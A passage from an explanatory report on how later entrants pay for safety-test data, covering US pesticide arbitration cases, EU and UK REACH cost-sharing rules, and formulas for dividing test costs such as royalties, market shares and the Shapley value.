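The law also discourages either company from stalling. If a follower refuses to take part in arbitration or to pay, the EPA must deny or cancel its registration. An originator that refuses to take part loses its claim to payment, and the EPA can still use its data. The companies split the arbitrators' fees equally. A court can review the award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.

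### Tests the EPA demands later

The EPA sometimes asks for new tests of a pesticide that several companies already sell. Each company then has 90 days to show that it is obtaining the data or has agreed to share the work or the cost with others. Companies that agree to cooperate have 60 days to settle the terms, after which any of them can go to arbitration. For fifteen years, later applicants must offer to pay for these tests, but the companies that ran them get no exclusivity. Coll argues that exclusivity would have led companies to duplicate the tests and discouraged them from working together.

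This arrangement avoids much of the argument about price. The companies are already on the market, so none of them is buying early entry, and the statute expressly refers to sharing the "cost" of developing the data. They can still disagree about how to divide the cost. In *FMC v. Tricon* (1985), a dispute over tests of the insecticide ethion, FMC wanted equal shares and Tricon wanted shares based on sales. The arbitrators endorsed neither formula, and the companies settled.

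### Stauffer v. PPG

FIFRA's section on followers gives no method for calculating "compensation". The first arbitrators to apply the 1978 rule had to decide what the word meant in a dispute over butylate, a weedkiller for maize. Stauffer Chemical had sold butylate since 1968, and its patent had expired in 1976. PPG Industries then registered its own butylate, relying on Stauffer's tests. After months of testimony that filled 2,700 pages, the arbitrators issued a unanimous award in June 1983.

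They first calculated what the relevant tests had cost. They left out duplicates and most studies from before 1970, which the EPA could use freely, and arrived at $2,930,000 in 1983 prices. They charged PPG half of this, $1,465,000, without discussing any other way to divide it.

The arbitrators then added a payment for time. PPG had entered the market about five years earlier than it could have done with its own tests, while Stauffer had lost sales during its own wait for approval. Because the value of an early start was hard to predict, they set a royalty on PPG's actual sales from 1983 to 1992:

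royalty per pound = $0.15 × (current price index ÷ price index for November 1982)

If prices had risen by 10%, PPG would have owed 16.5 cents a pound. From 1988 on, the number of pounds on which it paid royalties each year was capped at the highest annual figure from the first five years.

The arbitrators expected PPG to sell about 47 million pounds in those first five years, which would bring Stauffer about $7 million. Similar sales in the next five years would bring the total to about $14 million, the value Coll reports for PPG's early entry. Including its share of the testing costs, PPG could expect to pay about $15.5 million before inflation. That is more than five times what all the tests had cost, although PPG would also have lost five years of sales if it had run its own tests.

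Stauffer thought the award was too low, and PPG asked a federal court to set it aside, arguing that arbitrators could charge a later seller only for the cost of producing the data.

In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the statute set no pricing standard. The 1972 version had required "reasonable compensation for producing the test data", but in 1978 Congress deleted "reasonable" and the phrase about producing the data. The court concluded that Congress had done this deliberately, because the EPA's failure had convinced Congress that no single formula would work. Since there was no standard to follow, the court reasoned, arbitrators could not be guilty of misconduct for ignoring one. It left the award in place without deciding whether a royalty was a sensible way to price the data.

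### Paying for cost or for value

The case for charging later sellers for the value of the tests is that the tests save them time as well as money. The first company cannot sell its product while it runs the tests and waits for approval. A later seller that relies on those tests skips most of that delay, and a share of the laboratory bills does not reflect the time saved.

Originators also pay to test chemicals that never reach the market. The Supreme Court cited a finding that the average company screens and tests 20,000 chemicals for every new active ingredient it brings to market. A follower copies only successful products, so a payment based on one product's tests covers none of the money spent on the failures.

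Coll argues for basing compensation on cost alone, mainly because charging by value would defeat the purpose of the scheme. A follower that has to pay the full value of entering early is no better off than if the law had made it run its own tests. In the earlier invented example, a follower charged the full €15 million it expected to earn would have no reason to enter the market. The Justice Department warned Congress in 1977 that originators could use compensation to price data out of the reach of small competitors.

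Coll also finds support in the record of debates in Congress. A Senate report from 1972 describes compensation as a way of sharing the cost of tests that the government requires, and Leahy spoke in 1977 of a company's right to recover its "data generation costs". An EPA judge twice limited followers' payments to a share of the cost, but both rulings applied the 1972 wording, so they are weak evidence about the 1978 law. The court in the PPG case read the same history and concluded that Congress had left the choice open.

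On policy, Coll has the better argument where an originator has already had years without competition. Stauffer had sold butylate under patent for eight years, and it would have suffered its own delay whether or not PPG followed. The argument for basing payment on value is stronger when a follower can arrive before the originator has earned much from the product. FIFRA's ten-year wait now deals with most such cases, so there is less for the payment to make up.

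Some proposals fall in between. In 1977, the association of smaller pesticide companies suggested that followers should share one and a half times the original cost of the tests, or the cost of repeating them if that was lower. The extra half would have given originators some compensation for their risk without anyone having to estimate the follower's profits. Boyd (1986), in *Compensating Manufacturers Submitting Health and Safety Data to Support Product Registrations*, preferred to divide the cost according to how many manufacturers later wanted to sell the product.

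### What later arbitrators have done

For the 2001 malathion award, the panel added up what Cheminova and the previous owner of the data had spent on the studies, adjusted the total for inflation, and divided it almost equally. This split implies an adjusted total of roughly $26 million. The panel did not add a royalty for early entry, but the award was still nearly as large as the one against PPG because the studies had cost far more.

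Arbitrators have since considered adding a "risk premium" to cost, which pays the originator something for investing before anyone knew whether the product would succeed. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, in *Pesticide Data Compensation under FIFRA*, reports that one of its partners won the first award to take account of such a premium, and that the idea now comes up in other negotiations and arbitrations. Crowell & Moring's *2018 Data Compensation Workshop Program Agenda* listed the key issues in arbitration as whether a study qualifies for payment, how to allocate its cost, and what to add for risk and interest, but did not list royalties for early entry.

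Panels therefore now seem to usually start from the cost of the tests, with some additions. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one detailed award and the accounts of lawyers in the field. The 1986 ruling would not stop another panel from awarding a royalty.

### Monsanto and the promise of confidentiality

While companies argued about price, some originators argued that the government had no right to use their data for competitors at all. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides, claimed that the 1978 law violated the US Constitution's ban on taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trial court agreed, found that the scheme gave Monsanto's competitors "a free ride", and blocked it.

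The Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that test data could be property, because Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters, protected trade secrets as property. Whether the government had taken that property depended mostly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over, which changed with each version of the federal pesticide law.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law had promised | Can the EPA's use be a taking? |
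|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for trade secrets | Yes, if arbitration does not make up the loss |
| After 30 September 1978 | Ten years' exclusive use, then limited rights to payment | No |

For the earliest data, Monsanto pointed to a statute that punished officials who leaked trade secrets. The Court replied that a ban on unauthorised leaks did not guarantee that the government would never authorise disclosure, let alone that the EPA would never consult the data itself. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor did not join this part of the opinion.

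Between 1972 and 1978, the government explicitly promised by law that if a company labeled its data a trade secret and the EPA agreed, the agency would not publish the data or use them for a competitor. Monsanto had invested on that basis, so breaking the promise later could amount to a taking. Even then, Monsanto would first have to go through arbitration. If the award was less than the market value the data had lost, Monsanto could sue the federal government for the difference.

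Companies that submitted data after 1978 knew the terms in advance. The Court reasoned that they could hardly claim a taking when they had voluntarily given up their data in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide. It noted that Monsanto had kept expanding its research and submitting data under the new law. That is some evidence that the terms were tolerable, but companies had no other way to sell new pesticides in the United States.

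The Court also rejected Monsanto's argument that the scheme served only its competitors. Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and get products to buyers sooner, and the Court accepted these as public purposes. Under this ruling, a government that wants to let later sellers rely on existing test data is legally safest if it announces the terms before companies submit the data.

### Union Carbide and the use of arbitrators

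The Monsanto ruling left open whether Congress could send the pricing disputes to private arbitrators. Thirteen large manufacturers argued that it could not. Article III of the Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure and protected salaries, but the 1978 law left those judges little power to review an arbitrator's award.

In *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985), all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to uphold the arbitration scheme, though four did not join the main opinion. Writing that opinion, Justice O'Connor reasoned that the right to compensation came from FIFRA itself, as part of a public programme for judging whether pesticides are safe. Congress could have charged followers a fee to cover the cost of the data, or subsidised the originators directly, without involving a court. It could therefore leave the pricing to the companies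 and an arbitrator. She added that courts could still step in if an arbitrator committed fraud or misconduct or violated the Constitution, and that the follower had agreed to arbitration by choosing to rely on the data.

O'Connor also weighed practical concerns, calling the 1972 scheme a "near disaster" and warning that public health would be in danger if registrations stalled again. According to Coll, the EPA did not adopt workable rules for the scheme until August 1984, twelve years after Congress first required later sellers to pay, because courts had struck down its earlier attempts.

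The Court did not decide whether an originator could ask a judge to enforce an award. Griffin used that open question in 2001 to argue that the only penalty for not paying was the loss of its registration. The district court disagreed. Griffin's registration would have been cancelled more than three years after it began selling malathion, and Cheminova would still not have been paid. The district court confirmed the award in January 2002.

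Originators have since used this remedy. In 2015 the same court confirmed an award against Tagros, an Indian manufacturer that had refused to sign a negotiated $500,000 settlement with a group of companies that owned test data, as Bergeson & Campbell report in *U.S. District Court Affirms FIFRA Arbitration Award*.

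## How does the EU make chemical companies share tests and costs?

In the European Union, companies that make or import the same industrial chemical must register it together and share the cost of the safety tests. A company that registers later pays part of the cost of the tests it needs. Unlike a later entrant in the American pesticide market, it does not have to wait ten years to use them. The companies negotiate the price themselves. If they cannot agree, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can let the newcomer use the tests, and the owners can claim payment in court.

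### No data, no market

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, requires any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it in the EU. This principle is known as "no data, no market". Companies got extra time to register chemicals that were already on sale when the law took effect. The deadline was 2010 for the largest volumes and some of the most dangerous substances, 2013 for medium volumes and 2018 for the rest.

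The data a company must provide depend mainly on how much of the substance it makes or imports. Each band in the table adds requirements to those in the band above it.

| Tonnes a year | Examples of what the band adds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation, gene mutations in bacteria, harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study in rodents, short-term harm to fish |
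| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study, effects on unborn animals |
| 1,000 or more | A longer study of reproduction, sometimes a cancer study |

Instead of running a new test, companies can sometimes use results from a similar chemical, a method called read-across. Before starting one of the long animal studies in the two highest bands, a company must propose it to ECHA and get the agency's agreement.

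Registering a chemical is easier than getting approval for a drug or pesticide. Before a company sells a substance, ECHA checks that the file is complete but does not judge whether the substance is safe. Regulators later examine the contents of some files and can then demand more tests or restrict the substance.

### One substance, one registration

Under Article 11 of REACH, the companies that register a substance choose one company as lead registrant. The lead registrant submits the group's test summaries, proposals for new tests and conclusions about the substance's hazards. Each company separately reports its identity, how much of the substance it makes or imports, and how people use it.

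The arrangement forces competitors to work together, which creates a risk of collusion. Article 25 therefore allows them to exchange technical data, especially about the substance's properties, but not information about their production, sales or market shares.

A company can submit some or all of the test data itself if joint filing would be disproportionately expensive, if it would reveal commercially sensitive information, or if the company disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data. Even then, the company remains part of the same registration and may not repeat animal tests that others have done.

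### A late registrant, step by step

Suppose an importer wants to bring 50 tonnes of a solvent into the EU each year. Four companies have already registered the solvent, each at more than 100 tonnes a year.

Article 26 requires the importer to first send ECHA an inquiry that identifies its substance and lists the new studies it would otherwise have to run. ECHA replies with the names of the earlier registrants and the relevant study summaries they have submitted, and tells those registrants about the inquiry. The importer and the earlier registrants must make sure their substances are the same, because test results for one substance are of little use for a different one.

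The importer must then ask for the results of any tests on vertebrate animals that it needs. It cannot run its own, because under Article 26 such studies "shall not be repeated". For other tests, it can ask for the existing results or pay for new ones. American pesticide law lets a follower repeat any test if it is willing to pay. The EU's ban is mainly meant to protect animals. AI safety tests do not use animals, so a ban on repeating them would need a different justification.

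Some of the data may be free, because twelve years after a company submits a study summary for registration, others can use it to register the same substance without paying. The law firm Steptoe explains in *UK REACH and GB BPR* (2021) that the period starts when the company submits the summary, even if the laboratory finished the study years earlier. If the solvent's registrants submitted a study in May 2013, the importer has been able to use it for free since May 2025. If they added another in 2020, they can ask for payment for it until 2032.

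For newer studies, the two sides must negotiate. Article 27 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) requires both to make "every effort" to set the cost in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way". They can also take the question to arbitration if both agree.

If they agree, the importer buys a letter of access, which gives it the right to refer to the studies but usually does not make it an owner of them. The importer then joins the existing registration, adds information about its own business and can start selling once ECHA has accepted the file.

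### What a letter of access costs

*Fair, Transparent and Non-Discriminatory Cost Sharing in SIEFs* (Directors' Contact Group, 2014) gave pricing recommendations for the forums in which companies shared data before the 2018 deadline. Binding rules have since replaced most of these recommendations, but the paper describes in detail how companies arrive at a price.

Companies first value each study, usually at what a laboratory would charge to produce the same data today. They can instead use the original cost if they have good records of it. They may then add inflation and administrative costs, and deduct for any flaws in the study. A letter of access, which lets the buyer use the data, costs less if it covers only registration under REACH than if it covers use with any regulator.

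The group allowed owners to add a risk premium when they had paid for a study that might have failed, if they documented and justified the premium. But it considered charging a company more just for arriving late to be discriminatory. It also advised companies not to haggle over the price, because everyone who needs the same data should pay the same.

This is much closer to sharing costs than to the royalty that American arbitrators awarded in the butylate case, which charged the follower for entering the market early. But the law firm Steptoe's list of points to consider in negotiations over chemical data still includes a premium for early market access and compensation for lost opportunities.

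### The 2016 rules

By the second registration deadline in 2013, many companies were unhappy with their bills. The European Commission acknowledged in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) that data sharing had fallen short of expectations, and that small and medium-sized companies had suffered most. In *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions*, the legal news service Lexgo gave an early tally of the complaints in 25 REACH disputes. The most frequent included bills without a breakdown of costs, prices that didn't take the buyer's tonnage into account, and annual price increases without a good reason.

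The 2016 regulation addressed these complaints. Every agreement must now list the cost of each study and explain which legal requirement the study meets. It must also list administrative costs separately and justify them. A company pays only for information that it must submit itself, and it cannot be charged for the work of establishing that its substance is the same as the other companies'. Companies must record costs and payments each year and keep the records for at least twelve years after the latest study. If they can't agree on how to divide the costs, each pays an equal share of the cost of the information that its own registration requires.

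In the solvent example, suppose the studies required at 10 to 100 tonnes cost €200,000, and the extra studies for larger volumes cost €400,000. The importer needs only the first group. If five companies split the cost of that group equally, the importer owes €40,000 plus part of the administrative costs. A flat fee covering all the studies would have cost it €120,000.

The agreement must also provide for refunds when another company joins. The four earlier registrants had each paid €50,000 for the first group of studies, so each gets €10,000 back from the importer's €40,000. If a sixth company later joins with the same data needs, each company's share falls to about €33,300 and the importer gets a refund too. Companies may take into account that some refunds cost more to process than they are worth.

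Equal shares can still be expensive for a small business. The importer's €40,000 comes to €800 for each tonne it imports in its first year. A competitor importing 11 tonnes would pay the same amount, or about €3,600 a tonne. The tonnage bands reduce this effect but do not remove it.

Steptoe (2016) expected trouble for groups that charged a flat fee because they had many members and might not know which data each one needed. Companies with older agreements can avoid the itemised lists and refunds if they all consent, but a newcomer can still insist on both, including proof of what an older study cost.

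### When negotiations fail

The newcomer must wait at least one month after ECHA gives it the earlier registrants' names before it can take a dispute to the agency. According to ECHA's *Submit a dispute claim*, the newcomer must send correspondence showing that it tried to reach an agreement, and evidence that it told the other side about the claim. ECHA then asks the owners for their account of the dispute. If they miss the deadline, ECHA decides on the newcomer's evidence alone. The Directors' Contact Group pointed out that the procedure is free and does not require a lawyer, which matters to small companies.

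ECHA decides which side made every effort to agree, but it doesn't mediate or set the price. If it sides with the newcomer, it can let that company refer to the studies despite the owners' objections. Under Article 27, the newcomer must be able to show that it has paid a share of the cost, and the owners can sue in a national court if they think they are owed more. Like the American system, this keeps a dispute over money from delaying a competitor for years.

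The owners of some test data challenged such a decision before ECHA's Board of Appeal. ECHA had allowed competitors to refer to four studies on vertebrate animals, and the owners wanted surcharges on top of the basic cost. The Board dismissed the appeal, as Bergeson & Campbell report in *BoA Issues Landmark Decision In Data Sharing Dispute*. It held that once ECHA had reached its conclusion about the negotiations, the agency had to grant permission. The owners could still try to recover the costs that they said the surcharges covered.

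In another case, ECHA had concluded that it was manifestly unfair for a data owner to propose dividing the costs by two. According to Steptoe's summary, the Board of Appeal held that ECHA could examine the parties' efforts to agree but not the owner's formula. Under that approach, an owner could negotiate politely and promptly while asking for an unreasonable amount. By 2021, however, Steptoe saw the fairness of the terms themselves getting more attention in decisions, and found it hard to separate efforts from terms.

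The procedure can also be slow. On 12 December 2017, according to the ECHA Board of Appeal, one company asked for permission to refer to animal studies. ECHA made its decisions on 25 May 2018, six days before the last registration deadline, and the company appealed. A company in that position may have to stop sales while it argues about its data.

ECHA's published decisions show that it tends to be persuaded by evidence that one side delayed or made too little effort. ECHA reports that in December 2018 it ruled for one newcomer whose counterpart had delayed telling it the cost of a letter of access, and against another newcomer that had made too little effort to establish contact. Its lists from 2022 to January 2024 include at least nine decisions in the newcomer's favour, five of which have keywords about delays or missing replies. Earlier results were more mixed, with newcomers winning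 three of seven decisions from August to October 2013 in ECHA's list.

Formal disputes are rare compared with the tens of thousands of registrations. Most companies may find the price acceptable, or small importers facing a deadline may choose to overpay rather than spend months collecting evidence for a claim.

### Good data or shared errors?

In *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026), the consultancy CIRS Group reports that ECHA checked 16,100 registration files between 2009 and 2025. These covered 2,380 substances, an average of almost seven files per substance. If every company had tested separately, laboratories might have repeated some animal studies six times.

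The real saving is smaller. Companies with low volumes need fewer tests, some studies were available before REACH, and some companies would have shared data voluntarily to save money. So it is hard to say how many animals the ban on repeat tests has spared, but the number of companies per substance shows that many tests could have been repeated needlessly.

Joint filing can also improve the data. According to Kelly's *The global value of substance data*, the lead registrant collects the available studies and selects the best ones, and companies typically share all their test data on a substance's hazards, not just the animal tests. Kelly, who works for a chemicals consultancy, considers the REACH files the best data available. A small importer could hardly produce files as good on its own.

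The drawback is that if the lead registrant selects a poor study or misreads a good one, all the registrants submit the same wrong conclusion, and there is no independent test that might expose it. The other companies also have little reason to check the work closely when they have paid someone else to do it. For this reason, the Directors' Contact Group advised that buyers of a letter of access should receive the study summaries as well as permission to refer to them. It also reminded buyers that they were liable for what the lead registrant submitted in their name.

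Shared files also make errors easier to correct. In 2025 ECHA carried out 190 comprehensive checks covering more than 1,170 files, so each check reached about six companies. When ECHA finds a gap, it can require the registrants to fill it once and share the cost. A company that disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data can submit its own, which regulators can compare with the shared file.

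Whether joint filing does more good than harm therefore depends on how often somebody checks the files. By the end of 2025, ECHA had checked 23.5% of them, and just over 30% of those for substances that companies registered before 2019 at more than 100 tonnes a year. An error in an unchecked file could go unnoticed for years.

### Companies that do not register

Cost sharing also fails if companies can sell a chemical without registering it. Inspectors in 29 European countries made 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). Those importers paid nothing towards the tests, which gave them an advantage over companies that followed the rules. The growth of online shopping makes the problem harder to control because many small parcels go directly to consumers.

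The EU had planned to address this in a wider revision of REACH, which the Commission announced in 2020 and then repeatedly postponed. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, as the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. She argued that companies needed legal certainty. The Commission instead plans to simplify REACH by amending its technical annexes, and to strengthen enforcement.

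The rules on sharing data and costs therefore remain in place. The Commission could still use the annexes to require more data for chemicals sold in small volumes. Companies would then have to pay for more tests, which would probably be hardest on the smallest sellers.

### Britain loses access to the data

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it copied REACH into its own law for England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland continues to apply the EU version. Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), did not receive ECHA's test data on the roughly 20,000 substances on the British market that already had an EU registration, according to the *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) from Defra, the British environment ministry.

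British companies therefore faced having to register the same substances again. Many had only bought access to tests that other companies owned, and their agreements did not necessarily cover use outside the EU. Steptoe advised companies to sort their agreements by whether they clearly allowed such use, excluded it or were ambiguous. According to Kelly, owners of EU data had already faced many complications when companies needed the same studies for South Korea's chemicals law.

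Defra estimated that registering everything again under the original rules could cost industry about £2 billion by 2030 (range £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion), or around £100,000 per substance. In an earlier assessment, Defra attributed the cost to negotiations with European industry groups over data that they had already given ECHA. Much of the money would therefore have gone towards the right to use old tests and produced no new information about the chemicals. Companies also warned that some might not register at all, leaving fewer substances on the British market.

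Steptoe also asked whether it is fair for the owner of a study to charge British companies for it if European companies have already repaid the owner in full. The owner could argue that it is selling a new right in a new market, while a British buyer could argue that payments beyond the cost of the study are profit, which cost sharing is not supposed to produce. Refunding part of the British payments to the European companies that shared the original cost would satisfy both arguments. The EU's refund rules do not provide for this, because they apply only to agreements between companies subject to EU REACH.

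### The British government's response

In March 2026, Defra published a plan called the alternative transitional registration model (ATRm). Under it, a company registering one of the 20,000 substances will submit conclusions about the substance's hazards instead of the full package of tests. HSE will be able to request more data when it needs it. Britain will also follow EU decisions about chemicals unless it has compelling reasons not to. Jackson (2026) reports in *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm* that Defra then asked for comments on the legal text until 10 November 2026.

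Under the plan, HSE relies on the result of the European process without seeing all the evidence behind it, much as a drug regulator does when it accepts a generic because another country has approved the original.

Of the 241 organisations and companies that answered Defra's 2024 consultation, 75% agreed that removing the more detailed hazard data would not compromise safety. Most respondents were businesses, and almost 90% of the large and medium-sized ones agreed, while more than half of campaign groups and charities disagreed. The overall percentage therefore reflects the mix of respondents more than the safety of removing the data.

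Wildlife and Countryside Link (2026), a coalition of environmental groups, doubted that HSE could credibly depart from the EU's decisions without the underlying data. It added that if HSE requested the full data, companies would face the costs and delays that the plan was meant to avoid. Defra replied that HSE sets mandatory hazard classifications through a separate process that draws on a broad range of evidence. That answers only part of the objection, since HSE may also want the original studies when it considers restricting a chemical. The problem is smaller if Britain nearly always follows the EU, as the government intends.

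Some companies told Defra that they could face legal action if they copied hazard data from ECHA's website without paying the owners. Others expected no extra charge because their European partners had already agreed to let them use the data in Britain. The Chemical Business Association still expects costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH ATRm*. The Alliance of Chemical Associations wants Britain to recognise EU registrations in full, as it explains in *Alignment on REACH bans, authorisations and restrictions alone*. That would avoid a second registration but make Britain more dependent on a regulator it does not control.

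Delays are reducing what British companies may have to pay for test data. In July 2026 the government postponed the registration deadlines for the third time. Britain kept the twelve-year limit on compensation, which Steptoe notes runs from the date a company submitted the data in the EU. The original data for each group of substances will therefore be free to use before that group's new British deadline.

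| EU registration deadline | Data from that deadline free to use in Britain | New British deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | November 2022 | 2029 |
| May 2013 | May 2025 | 2030 |
| May 2018 | May 2030 | 2031 |

Companies may still have to pay for studies that registrants added after those EU deadlines. They also need a copy of the older data, which the owners may not want to supply for free. But much of the £2 billion cost would have shrunk with time even without a new model. Waiting leaves HSE without full registrations for several more years.

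## How can the cost of a test be divided fairly?

By default, EU companies that need the same chemical test each pay an equal share of its cost. Other laws and proposals base the shares on output or sales, or use a royalty instead. Suppose company A spends $1.2 million testing a product. Over the next five years, A sells $60 million of it, and two followers, B and C, sell $30 million and $10 million.

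| Rule | Cost to A ($ thousand) | Cost to B | Cost to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Shares by sales | 720 | 360 | 120 |
| 2% royalty paid to A | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| Same royalty, but all sales double | −400 (a gain) | 1,200 | 400 |

Equal shares are hardest on the smallest seller, C, which pays 4% of its sales while A pays less than 1%. If the companies split the cost in proportion to sales, each pays 1.2% of its sales, so larger companies have no advantage. But A then pays most of the bill, even though it also took the risk of testing first.

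The royalty depends on the followers' sales, not on what the tests cost. If the product fails, A recovers very little, and if all sales double, A receives $1.6 million for tests that cost $1.2 million. Followers take less risk under a royalty because they owe nothing until they sell something. But unlike a fixed payment, a royalty grows with each sale, so followers will probably pass part of it on to buyers.

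### Shares by volume

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA can order tests of an industrial chemical. Each company that the order covers must either run the tests or get an exemption and reimburse those who do. If the companies cannot agree on the amount, any of them can ask for a hearing. The hearing officer starts from a formula in eCFR's *Data Reimbursement* (1983), part of the online code of US federal regulations:

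company's payment = total cost of the tests × (company's volume ÷ total volume)

A company that makes or imports 10% of the chemical pays 10% of the cost. The officer presumes that this share is fair but can adjust it, for example to reflect how the payment would affect competition or how much exposure to the chemical each company causes. A company that puts a few tonnes into a household spray may expose more people than one that ships thousands of tonnes in sealed tanks.

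The shared cost can include interest, a reasonable profit for the tester, and the cost of repeating a test that failed through no negligence of the tester. It cannot include tests beyond those the EPA specified. A company that does extra tests must pay for them alone, so the rule doesn't encourage companies to investigate a chemical more thoroughly than the order requires.

The rule also covers duplicate tests. Suppose two manufacturers run the same test, one for $600,000 and the other for $400,000, and an exempt company makes 10% of the chemical. The exempt company owes 10% of the cost of each test, or $60,000 to the first manufacturer and $40,000 to the second, even though it did not ask for the test to be repeated. The two manufacturers owe each other nothing for that test.

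There is little experience to judge the formula by. It applies only after private negotiations fail, and Bergeson & Campbell's *Leveraging Chemical Data More Efficiently* (2025) reports that regulators have largely ignored the reimbursement mechanism.

### Market shares in the atrazine case

Pesticide arbitrators have sometimes divided costs by market share, although the pesticide law does not require it. The reasoning is that a company with a larger market share gains more from being allowed to sell, so it should pay more of the cost (Rius Sanjuan, Love and Weissman, *Protection of Pharmaceutical Test Data*, 2006).

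The weedkiller atrazine shows how much difference this can make. Drexel began selling it in the 1970s, relying on tests by a predecessor of Syngenta. After an arbitration divided the cost by market share, the companies agreed to divide the cost of future tests the same way. Federal appeals judge Deborah Cook (2016) describes what followed in *Drexel Chemical Company v. Albaugh, Inc*.

In 2007 the companies went to arbitration over two further groups of studies. The arbitrators put Drexel's market share at 6.3% for the first group and 8% for the second. Drexel had already paid $1.5 million for the first group and had to pay another $131,340. It owed $2,393,662 for the second.

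The formula that arbitrators choose can determine whether a small follower survives. Drexel's part of the cost was about $4 million. If the arbitrators simply applied those percentages to the cost, the studies cost about $56 million in total. An equal split between the two companies, like the one that arbitrators imposed in the malathion case, would then have cost Drexel about $28 million.

Dividing costs by market share also leads to disputes. Part of Drexel's market share came from another company, Albaugh, which sold atrazine under Drexel's registration and had promised to cover half of Drexel's future payments for data. In 2006, when Drexel sent it a bill for $750,000, Albaugh ended the contract. Drexel sued in 2008, and the case went through two trials and two appeals before it ended in 2016. Albaugh had to pay the $750,000 and another $841,726, plus interest, for its half of the cost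 of studies dated 2006 or earlier.

Witnesses at the second trial said that originators often do not pursue followers that have left the market, though some do. A sharing rule therefore has to specify which years' sales count and what a company that leaves still owes.

### Royalties for drug trials

Rius Sanjuan and colleagues proposed a payment system for countries under pressure to adopt data exclusivity for drugs. A generic company could rely on the originator's trials from the day the drug was first registered anywhere. For up to five years it would contribute to their cost in one of two ways:

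- a royalty, set at 4% of the generic's net sales unless the companies or the regulator chose another rate
- a share of the trial costs, equal each year to one fifth of the total multiplied by the generic company's share of world sales of the drug

If the trials cost $50 million and the generic company had 0.1% of the world market, the second method would charge it $50 million × 1/5 × 0.001 = $10,000 a year. A company selling only in one small country would never have to pay half the cost of trials that served the whole world.

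The two methods charge the same amount when the drug's annual world sales are five times the cost of its trials, or $250 million in this example. The royalty is higher if the drug sells more than that and lower if it sells less. The generic company's size doesn't affect this comparison, because both payments rise in proportion to the company's sales.

To claim any money, the originator would have to publish its independently verified trial costs and the drug's worldwide revenue. It would also have to win approval for the drug in the country within a year of the drug's first approval abroad, which would discourage companies from neglecting poorer markets. The costs could include an adjustment for the risk of failure. If only one drug in five succeeded and each failure cost as much as a success, a full adjustment would multiply the $10,000 by five, to $50,000.

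Reichman had suggested such payments earlier but doubts that anyone can calculate the costs. Governments have never found a satisfactory way to calculate the cost of developing a drug, and regulators in poorer countries would have even more trouble. Even if they succeeded, they could hardly tell how much of that cost the originator had already earned back in rich countries.

*Secrecy, Monopoly, and Access to Pharmaceuticals in International Trade Law* (Fellmeth, 2004) offers more elaborate formulas. Its "Re-adjustable Royalties Model" accounts for the initial cost of research, interest over time, the number of companies taking part and their ability to pay. Reichman raises the same objection to these formulas, calling them elegant but complicated.

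Reichman would instead charge generic companies a flat 1% to 4% of sales for no more than five years, with the lowest rates in the poorest countries. The upper limit comes from Canada, which until 1992 charged a standard 4% royalty for compulsory licences on drug patents. Reichman admits that a flat rate only approximates the originator's costs and may overpay that company, but argues that it avoids both a "quixotic hunt" for the true figure and the lawsuits that would follow.

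That is a good reason to prefer a royalty for drugs, where most of the argument is about how to count failures. It is less persuasive for individual safety tests, because a laboratory's invoice shows what a test cost. The malathion arbitrators added up the cost of 118 studies. According to Rius Sanjuan and colleagues, pesticide arbitrators may also draw an unfavourable conclusion if an originator does not supply its figures, which gives originators a reason to keep records. A royalty can also be added to a share of the cost, as in the Stauffer award, but the cost must then still be calculated.

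### Data games

The rules so far assume that one company owns all the tests. Under REACH, several companies may each own some of the studies that everyone needs, and two may own the same study. Dehez and Tellone devised a method for this situation in *Data games* (2008). It comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups divide what they gain by working together.

The method values each piece of data at its replacement cost, meaning what it would cost to produce today. Because the tests already exist, the companies have no new bill to divide. They only have to decide who compensates whom, and the payments must add up to zero.

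In the authors' example, four companies need four items of data with replacement costs of 6, 4, 10 and 12, or 32 in total.

| Company | Owns | Cost of producing what it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 32 |
| 2 | Item 1 | 26 |
| 3 | Items 1 and 2 | 22 |
| 4 | Items 3 and 4 | 10 |

The same calculation works for any group. Companies 2 and 4 together lack only item 2, so they would need to spend 4. Companies 3 and 4 together have every item, so they would need to spend nothing.

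The first way to set the payments is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Suppose the companies join the group one at a time. Each pays the amount its arrival adds to the cost of the missing data, or receives the amount its arrival takes off. If they join in numerical order, company 1 pays 32, company 2 brings item 1 and receives 6, company 3 brings item 2 and receives 4, and company 4 brings the rest and receives 22. This method favors whoever comes last, so the Shapley value averages each company's results over all 24 possible orders.

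Dehez and Tellone show that the average reduces to a short formula:

company's payment = (replacement cost of all the data ÷ number of companies) − the company's share of the cost of each item it owns

If two companies own an item, each one's share is half. A negative result means that the company receives money. In the example, every company starts with a charge of 32 ÷ 4 = 8:

- Company 1 owns nothing and pays 8.
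- Company 2 deducts half of item 1 and pays 8 − 3 = 5.
- Company 3 deducts half of item 1 and all of item 2, and pays 8 − 3 − 4 = 1.
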